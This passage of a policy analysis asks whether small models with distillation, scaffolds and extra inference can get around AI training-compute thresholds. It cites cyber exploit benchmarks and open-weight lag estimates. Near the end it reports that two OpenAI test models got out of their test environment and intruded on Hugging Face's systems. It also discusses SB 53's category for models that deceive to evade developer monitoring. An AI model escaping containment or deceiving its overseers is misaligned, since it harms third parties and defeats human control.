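The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Ord relies on Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 work, as do Pistillo and Villalobos, and that work predates reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla uses newer data but miscalculates the headline figure, which is based on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 is 14.4, or just under 1.2 orders. The corrected figure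 is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and it means the trade takes less additional inference compute than the headline figure suggests.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of inference compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, so it uses less compute per token. If it has a third as many parameters, generating 14 times as many tokens takes about five times the inference compute.

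### Where the gains stop

An exchange rate between training and inference compute is useful only while extra inference keeps helping. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that this range often spans a few orders of magnitude. To look for plateaus, Ruiloba Portilla grouped published results on four tests by the number of tokens each model used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. The project was part of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

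Gains tailed off at high token counts for models from every release period. Newer models scored higher and could generally use more tokens before they stopped improving. At any given token count, models trained with more compute scored higher. This evidence suggests that extra inference compute can bring a small model's performance closer to a larger one's, but the larger model can also use extra inference compute and can reach higher scores.

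Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. Many of the training-compute values are outside estimates, and few models fall into each combination of date, training compute and token count. The tests lean toward science and mathematics. The data also cover single runs of each test, so they don't show whether repeated attempts with a checker would level off at the same point.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and each has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute, an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23. Both are below the European threshold. The larger model scored higher at every token budget that Ruiloba Portilla compared.

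How much each model gained from longer reasoning depended on the task. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that on hard tasks, inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. The exact ratios are unreliable because each rate of gain was calculated from only two settings.

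Brown and colleagues found a similar split in 2024 when they gave two Llama 3 models equal inference compute. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter model solved more problems in at least one attempt than the 70-billion-parameter model, because it could make more attempts. On harder programming-contest problems, the larger model was almost always the better use of compute.

Cybersecurity results give more reason for concern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains did not plateau in that range. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement. In AISI's other cyber tests, each doubling of tokens added about the same amount to the success rate, so steady progress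 on hard tasks requires exponentially more tokens.

These results are consistent with the plateaus on question-and-answer tests, because an agent attacking a network keeps getting new information from it, while a model answering a science question can only reread its own reasoning. But the cyber results concern frontier models, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks with large budgets. On AISI's cyber tasks, the gap between newer and older models widened as the budget grew. If small models resemble older frontier models in this respect, large budgets could put them further behind.

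Some small models have caught up with larger ones on particular tests. A position paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), cites a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed on par with OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, using a system that repeatedly combined several candidate solutions into better ones. The paper also notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, but it says that inference can offset pretraining only "within limits".

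In *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Caparelli Piochi argued that such cases separate training compute from capability. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a model below the threshold could match a leading model of its time. It is weaker evidence of how much inference compute can replace training compute, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

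The poster also states that small models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger, but it does not name the tasks. The abstract of *The Inference Gap* notes that a company may test a model for dangerous abilities with one inference budget and later sell it with a larger one, so the test can miss abilities that appear only with longer reasoning. This problem affects models above the thresholds as much as those below.

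### When the saving runs out

A developer pays for training once but for inference with every query. The following hypothetical example compares a model at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one at the European threshold of 10^25. It assumes that the smaller model needs 25 times as many tokens to give equally good answers. Ruiloba Portilla states this figure, and Ord's formula gives a similar one.

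Both models are "compute-optimal", meaning their developer balanced size and training data to minimize prediction error for the compute used. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N², where N is the number of parameters.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Parameters | 913 billion | 289 billion |
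| Training tokens | 18.3 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| Tokens per query | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Inference compute per query | 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP |

Choosing the small model saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses about 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP more per query. After about 714 million queries, the developer has used more compute in total than if it had trained the large model.

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, using the small model saves about $63 million in training and adds about 9 cents to the cost of each query. A service with 100 million queries a day would use up that saving in about a week, while a company with 10,000 a day would take almost 200 years. The extra 9 cents is a lot for a free chatbot but almost nothing for a legal analysis or a search for a flaw in valuable software. Waiting time could also matter. At 100 tokens per second, the large model would finish in under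 two minutes and the small one in about 42 minutes, unless the system could split the work into parallel attempts.

The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

- With 14.4 times the tokens, the ratio in Ruiloba Portilla's data, it rises to about 1.4 billion queries.
- If the large model needs a million tokens per task, about the average on AgencyBench, it falls to about 7 million tasks.
- If the developer trains both models on 100 tokens per parameter, it rises to about 1.6 billion queries, because both models are smaller and cheaper to run.

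Overtraining means training a small model on far more data than the compute-optimal rule suggests. Roberts and colleagues found that developers who expect to sample a model many times should overtrain heavily. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model can produce 70 tokens with the inference compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses to produce one. They fitted their formulas to 106 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and extrapolated to 10^25 FLOP. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a checker that always identifies the right attempt.

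The laws count the operations used in overtraining, so overtraining doesn't lower a model's total. But a compute threshold limits the product of parameters and training tokens, not either one alone. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can train a model with few parameters on many tokens, and get a model that takes little compute per run and so can be run many times.

Real prices can also favour the small model more than the example does. Brown and colleagues compared the cost of running three models on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% for about $11 in total. A single attempt per problem solved 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51 and 24.0% with GPT-4o for $39. These are 2024 customer prices, which include profit margins. The DeepSeek result again depends on using the benchmark's tests to pick the right attempt.

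Inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Falling prices let more people afford long runs, but they change the break-even point only if the small model improves faster than the large one.

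Pistillo and Villalobos accept that trading training compute for inference compute may make little economic sense for developers, because it makes every interaction more expensive. It suits a few valuable uses much better than a mass product. But Ord argues that a malicious user who needs help with only a few tasks, such as obtaining a weapon, can afford enormous amounts of inference for each. More models could then be capable enough for such a user, including models whose developers never meant to compete with frontier models.

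### Inference that trains the next model

Ord describes a second way in which inference could weaken thresholds. Instead of paying for long reasoning each time a customer asks a question, a developer can use it to produce training data. The process, called iterated distillation and amplification, has three steps:

1. The developer gives the current model much more inference compute, so that its answers improve.
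2. It trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra compute.
3. It repeats both steps, starting from the new model.

DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the program play much better. After every 25,000 games the program played against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the network and search had chosen together. Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

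After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network alone was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had moved much of the benefit of search into the weights, so the program no longer needed much inference compute to play well.

Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules always determine who won. Language models have comparably reliable checkers in formal mathematics and parts of programming, but not in most other work. Stroebl and colleagues warn that when a faulty checker selects training examples, wrong answers get into the data and limit what the next model can learn. A model may also learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

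There is little direct evidence that the full loop works for language models. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it, though OpenAI had reportedly used many runs of o1 to train o3. Developers already do the training step alone when they distil a stronger model's reasoning traces.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for the loop are in place. Model size relative to the compute-optimal size has fallen by about 42% a year, which makes models cheaper to run. The cost of running a standard set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Lower inference costs make synthetic data cheaper to produce, but they don't show that repeated rounds of training on it keep improving a model.

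The European count includes inference used to generate private training data, unlike inference used to answer customers. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth and trains the model further on it. Writing the data, including the rejected nine-tenths, takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the training takes 6 × 10^23. Four such rounds would total 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeding the European threshold even without the original pretraining. The California, New York and Illinois statutes clearly count only the training, which is less than a quarter of the total in this example.

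## How close a small model with a scaffold comes to the frontier

The avoidance argument works only if a small model can make up for missing training compute with some mixture of distillation, later training, a scaffold and extra inference. Whether the mixture is enough depends on whether the model has to match today's best system, which keeps improving, or the fixed level of ability that lawmakers worried about when they set a threshold. People often cite evidence about one of these targets as if it settled the question for the other.

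### A fixed level and a moving frontier

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly twice the European threshold. The table compares it with later models, using training-compute estimates and scores from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI describes the compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
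|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | no estimate | 158 |

All three open-weight models in the table are below the European threshold and score far above GPT-4. If the threshold was meant to cover models as capable as GPT-4, it now misses some of them, because developers can reach that level with a quarter of GPT-4's compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute, but nearly six months later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scores 154.

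The EU's legal test for "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as those models improve. The harms that worried lawmakers become possible at a roughly fixed level of capability. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out, although defenders may have fixed the flaws it could exploit by then.

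A scaffold can raise a small model to a fixed level of performance without bringing it closer to the frontier, because larger models can use the scaffold too. On the harder GAIA questions in Starace's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a planner, actor and rater beat the larger Claude Opus 4.7 with the plain ReAct loop, but Opus did better still with the same planner, actor and rater setup.

### Coding, research and question answering

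When a small model matches a frontier model, the task is usually narrow, as with the equipment-request agent built on Gemma 4 26B. On broader tests, the strongest challengers are large open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026.

GLM-5.3's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 could be on either side of the European threshold, but it would need more than 20 times GLM-4.7's compute to reach the American one.

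Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 compares the model with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and with two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so the difference between them comes entirely from later training.

| Test | Kind of task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
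| DeepSWE | software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions | 54.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| CyberGym | finding software flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | building exploits | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

On the first four tests, GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models or within six points of them. On PostTrainBench, where an agent does AI research by training a base model to perform better, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and the best model in the comparison scored 41.8.

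Z.ai gave these runs generous limits of six hours per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, and 163,840 output tokens on Humanity's Last Exam. For scaffolds, it used Anthropic's Claude Code on the command-line tasks and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE, both ordinary tools that any other developer could have used.

Some of the ties may reflect the limits of the tests rather than equal ability. Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaves little room to separate the best models, and five of the eight in the card scored between 87.9 and 88.8 or just below. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 and the best model scored 34.6. GLM-5.2 scored only 4.6, though it had been just seven points behind GLM-5.3 on the older version. Epoch AI describes the same problem in cybersecurity, where nearly solved benchmarks at first hid how far Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing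 exploits.

### Repeating a frontier model's discoveries

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected organisations, had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The best known was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Within two days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight small or open-weight models had spotted the same flaw. Fort founded AISLE, a company that runs its own flaw-finding system, and argues that the system matters more than the model.

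Fort gave the models in that test a lot of help by isolating the faulty function and explaining where its data came from before asking each model to assess it. Mythos, by contrast, had found the flaw in a whole codebase. Fort acknowledges that the test doesn't show small models could discover the flaw and exploit it from start to finish.

The models were also poor at recognising safe code. Fort later gave six of them the repaired function three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b labelled it safe every time, while gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in all three runs. The models differed more sharply on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. While gpt-oss-120b explained the flaw fully, Qwen3 32B labelled the code safe.

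Fort, in *System Over Model*, then replaced the hand-picked function with a simple scaffold that goes through a codebase file by file:

1. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on the file.
2. The model looks for flaws, using the briefing and prompts with examples of common memory errors.
3. The model reviews each suspected flaw in several rounds, with the results of text searches across the whole codebase, and a final call decides whether to keep it.

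Fort ran six models on the file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, found the flaw in two of three runs. gpt-oss-120b found it in all three, and Qwen3 32B found it in one. Only Qwen3 32B wrongly reported the flaw in the repaired file, and it did so once. Both gpt-oss models are below the European training-compute threshold.

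Choosing that file in advance still made the task easier. A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel covers about 35,000 files, so if the scaffold wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have 350 false reports to read. When Fort scanned the kernel with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano, hundreds of reports remained after the automatic review. Fort took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and examined them with stronger coding assistants. Some described real, previously unreported bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix. The experiments cost under $100 in total model fees.

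That is good evidence that a cheap model can find some real flaws if the software around it supplies the search plan, the security knowledge and a filter. It is weaker evidence that the model could replace Mythos, because the scaffold reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main system had found earlier, and Fort expects it to miss many complex logical errors.

Other attempts have had mixed results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scaffold on about 50 FreeBSD files with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a rerun made that result less clear. A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports repeating Mythos's findings with an open-source scaffold. That work used commercial models, so it is better evidence about scaffolds than about models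 below a threshold.

Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder programs, but that a good scaffold closed most of the gap. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. But tests of building exploits soon showed that Opus was not the frontier in this field.

### ExploitGym

Finding a flaw is usually easier than turning it into a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the browser engine V8 and the Linux kernel. An agent receives the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, then has two hours to produce a working exploit. The researchers switched off common software defences for the main test, then reran the solved tasks with them on.

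| Model | Scaffold | Solved, defences off | Solved, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 0 |

GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the test, solved 4 tasks, while Mythos Preview solved 157 in the same scaffold. Mythos had some extra instructions, but they are unlikely to explain a difference that large. Refusals don't explain it either, since GLM-5.1 declined only 23 tasks. The score may still understate what a determined developer could get from GLM-5.1, because each model had one attempt per task and no specialised security tools.

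With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 solved tasks within the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

Other tests of exploit building showed a similar gap in mid-2026. ExploitBench has 41 flaws and awards its top tier for full control of the target program. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview reached that tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 2, and that no other model reached it. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, Moonshot's new open-weight model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

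The open-weight scores then rose quickly. In August, Z.ai reported results on 869 of the ExploitGym tasks:

| Model | Solved in 2 hours | Solved in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 120 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 |

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has a two-hour score of 12.1% of the tasks. This is close to the spring's second-best score, the 13.4% that GPT-5.5, still less than four months old, had achieved in the May study. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ slightly and Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol was solving 24.9%, the summer's best score and about twice GLM-5.3's.

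A regulator concerned with exploits would have reason to care about how capable a model is, as well as how far it trails the frontier. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Better closed models existed by then, but these exploits could still be used against people running vulnerable browsers.

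### How many months behind

Researchers often express the gap as a delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the delay was 177 days.

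These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka finds that several leading open-weight models were between two and six months behind at release.

Averages over longer periods fall within the same range. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than the three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Dborin's *Prediction* averages 18 benchmarks and finds a steady delay of just under five months, although a popular index suggested that the delay was shrinking.

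*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind the frontier on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer lag may be the better estimate for unfamiliar work.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyberattack ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with 100 million tokens per run, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2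 and $85 with either Opus model. The institute cautions that these results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

None of these estimates covers only models below a compute threshold. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, so it would cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 30 trillion training tokens. A developer restricted to models below that threshold might therefore be further behind the frontier than the open-weight averages suggest. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would probably matter much less.

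### Why the gains do not multiply

Even if distillation, a scaffold and extra inference each replace some training compute, their gains may not multiply. Suppose a distilled model has a counted total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. Suppose also that distillation is worth 2.5 times the compute, as in the MiniLLM result, that a scaffold is worth 5 times, as in many of the cases Davidson and colleagues surveyed, and that the developer uses enough extra inference to replace another factor of 10. Multiplying these gains would make the model equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

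| Assumption | Combined gain | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs an ability that none of the techniques supplies | 1 | 5 × 10^24 |
| All three techniques fix the same mistakes | 10 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Each technique keeps its full gain | 2.5 × 5 × 10 = 125 | 6.3 × 10^26 |

Depending on the assumption, the finished system performs like a model trained with less compute than the European threshold or like one trained with six times the American threshold. The three inputs are also uncertain, and they come from different tests and different generations of models.

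Z.ai's ExploitGym results allow a rare test of whether the gains from training and from extra time multiply. Later training raised the number of tasks solved in two hours from 29 with GLM-5.2 to 105 with GLM-5.3, a factor of 3.6. Extending the limit to six hours raised GLM-5.2's score to 39, a factor of 1.34. If the two gains multiplied, GLM-5.3 would solve about 141 tasks in six hours. It solved 130, presumably because it could already solve in two hours some of the tasks that GLM-5.2 needed extra time for.

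That error is small only because the gain from extra time had been measured on almost the same model. Kimi K3's score rose by a factor of 1.94 with the longer time limit. Applying that factor to GLM-5.3 would have predicted 204 solved tasks, more than 50% above the true figure.

The techniques can also help one another. With four more hours, GLM-5.2 solved only 10 more tasks, while GLM-5.3 solved 25 more, so later training made the extra time more useful in absolute terms. Multiplying the separate gains therefore doesn't give a strict upper limit on the combined gain. But Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from five and a half more hours, which no estimate based on Mythos Preview would have predicted.

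Even in the most generous row of the table, the small model does not match the frontier. Fully equipped, it performs like a model trained with 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would beat a large model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and used without a scaffold or extra inference. But if the large model's developer added the same scaffold and the same increase in inference, which together are equivalent to 50 times more training compute, the large model would perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the small model would be behind by a factor of 40.

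## Whether developers stay below thresholds on purpose

A developer that keeps its model below a compute threshold gives up some capability, since a rival can use the same scaffold with a larger model. It may also spend more on inference for each customer. The third premise of the avoidance argument is that these losses are smaller than the cost of complying with the law. If they are usually larger, few developers have a motive to avoid a threshold, and something else must explain why many capable models fall below it.

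### What compliance costs and what a smaller model costs

Complying with the American laws mostly takes staff time, because the duties are largely to assess risks and keep documents up to date. In California, for example, a large frontier developer must publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days and justify it, according to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025).

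Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP of compute costs about $7 million and 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. The example below simply assumes that compliance takes 20 full-time employees at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year.

Suppose a company plans a training run at 1.2 times a legal threshold and considers cutting it to 0.9 times. By Ord's formula, the smaller model would need about 1.5 times its usual inference compute to perform as well as the larger one. If both models are compute-optimal, the smaller one has 13% fewer parameters and uses less compute per token, so the company's inference costs would rise by about 31%. The table assumes that the model stays in service for one year.

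| | American line (10^26) | European line (10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on training | $21 million | $2.1 million |
| Saved on compliance | $6 million | $6 million |
| Increase in inference costs | 31% | 31% |
| Yearly inference bill below which the smaller model is cheaper, ignoring the law | $69 million | $7 million |
| The same limit, including compliance | $88 million | $26 million |

The law changes the decision only for a company whose inference bill falls between the last two figures. A company with a smaller bill would choose the smaller model even without the law, and one with a larger bill would train the bigger model and comply.

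At the American threshold, a smaller model saves more than three times as much on training as on compliance, so a company that chooses one usually has an ordinary business reason. A company would also save the full $6 million on compliance only if its revenue exceeded $500 million. If such a company spends more than about 18% of that revenue on inference, staying below the threshold loses it money. At the European threshold, training runs are much cheaper and there is no revenue test, so compliance could be the main reason for choosing the smaller model.

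Penalties also give developers a reason to stay below the thresholds. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a serious threat to a company that spends $7 million on a training run.

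The example leaves out burdens that are harder to express in dollars, including delay and the loss of trade secrets. The three state laws require developers to publish information but not to wait for approval, so compliance need not delay a release by much. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended stricter rules, including independent testing throughout training and deployment and a state power to order a model's shutdown. If legislators applied such rules only above a compute threshold, developers would have much more reason to stay below it. If the rules covered all AI companies, as the Governor's release proposes for its baseline standards, developers could not avoid them by using less training compute.

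### Who could gain

A large laboratory that has already trained a frontier model has little to gain in California or New York by keeping its next model below the threshold, because its company-wide duties apply whatever it trains next. A smaller model would spare it some paperwork, but that benefit is trivial compared with the harm of falling behind competitors. The laboratory could gain more in the EU, but only by keeping the training compute of the models it offers there below 10^25 FLOP.

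A mid-sized developer near a threshold has a stronger motive to stay below it, because doing so avoids the heavier rules altogether. California's legislators reduced the number of companies in this position by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, which records that they also dropped a requirement for independent audits. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. This could help a developer avoid the law, since it can plan a training run around 10^26 without worrying that an official will change the threshold.

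A company building on open weights usually has no threshold to avoid. It never intended to spend tens of millions of dollars on pretraining, and any duties that apply fall on the developer of the original model. The company mainly gives up access to the newest abilities. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A company might accept that delay to save money, keep its data on its own machines or modify the model, whatever the law required.

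A mid-sized company close to the European threshold therefore has the strongest motive to stay below it. The developers that get the most attention in the American debate have much less reason to avoid a threshold.

### Most Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI ability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that he credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms rather than more compute.

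McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. It might still exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the state laws do not mention. If Anthropic distilled some of these models from larger ones, the total might also exclude the compute used to train the larger models. A model could then stay well below 10^26 partly by relying on a larger model whose training exceeded that amount.

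The word "most" suggests that some models released that year did exceed the threshold. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer with company-wide duties, and it gains little from keeping its other models smaller. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A company trying to stay outside the law would be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold. But the request is weak evidence of motive, because a lower threshold would also impose duties on competitors, and the claim about efficiency is good publicity.

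Earlier evidence suggests that models below 10^26 were normal for Anthropic before SB 53. A writer quoted by Willison (2025) said in March 2025 that Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as not a 10^26 model. It had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger. California adopted its threshold about six months later, so Anthropic can't have kept that model below 10^26 in response to the California law. The timing doesn't completely rule out a legal motive, though, because Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold until January 2025.

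A company whose models each use little training compute may still spend heavily on compute overall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. A developer can spend that money on experiments, on serving customers and on several models without any one model crossing the threshold.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also said that reliance on the compute threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, outside regulation. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and intruded on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither this incident nor similar ones that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later triggered California's disclosure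 rules.

California officials said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. "Reporting threshold" could mean the compute line, the definition of a reportable incident, or both. SB 53 itself recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
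2. A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is therefore outside the first three categories, whatever the model's training compute. Nothing in the public accounts of the July incident suggests harm on that scale.

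It is less clear whether the fourth category applies. The intrusion happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, but a test of hacking ability is not necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer. Officials would still have to find that the model deceived its developer and that catastrophic risk was materially higher. Unless the facts fit this category, the intrusion was not an incident under the definition, and OpenAI had no duty to report it.

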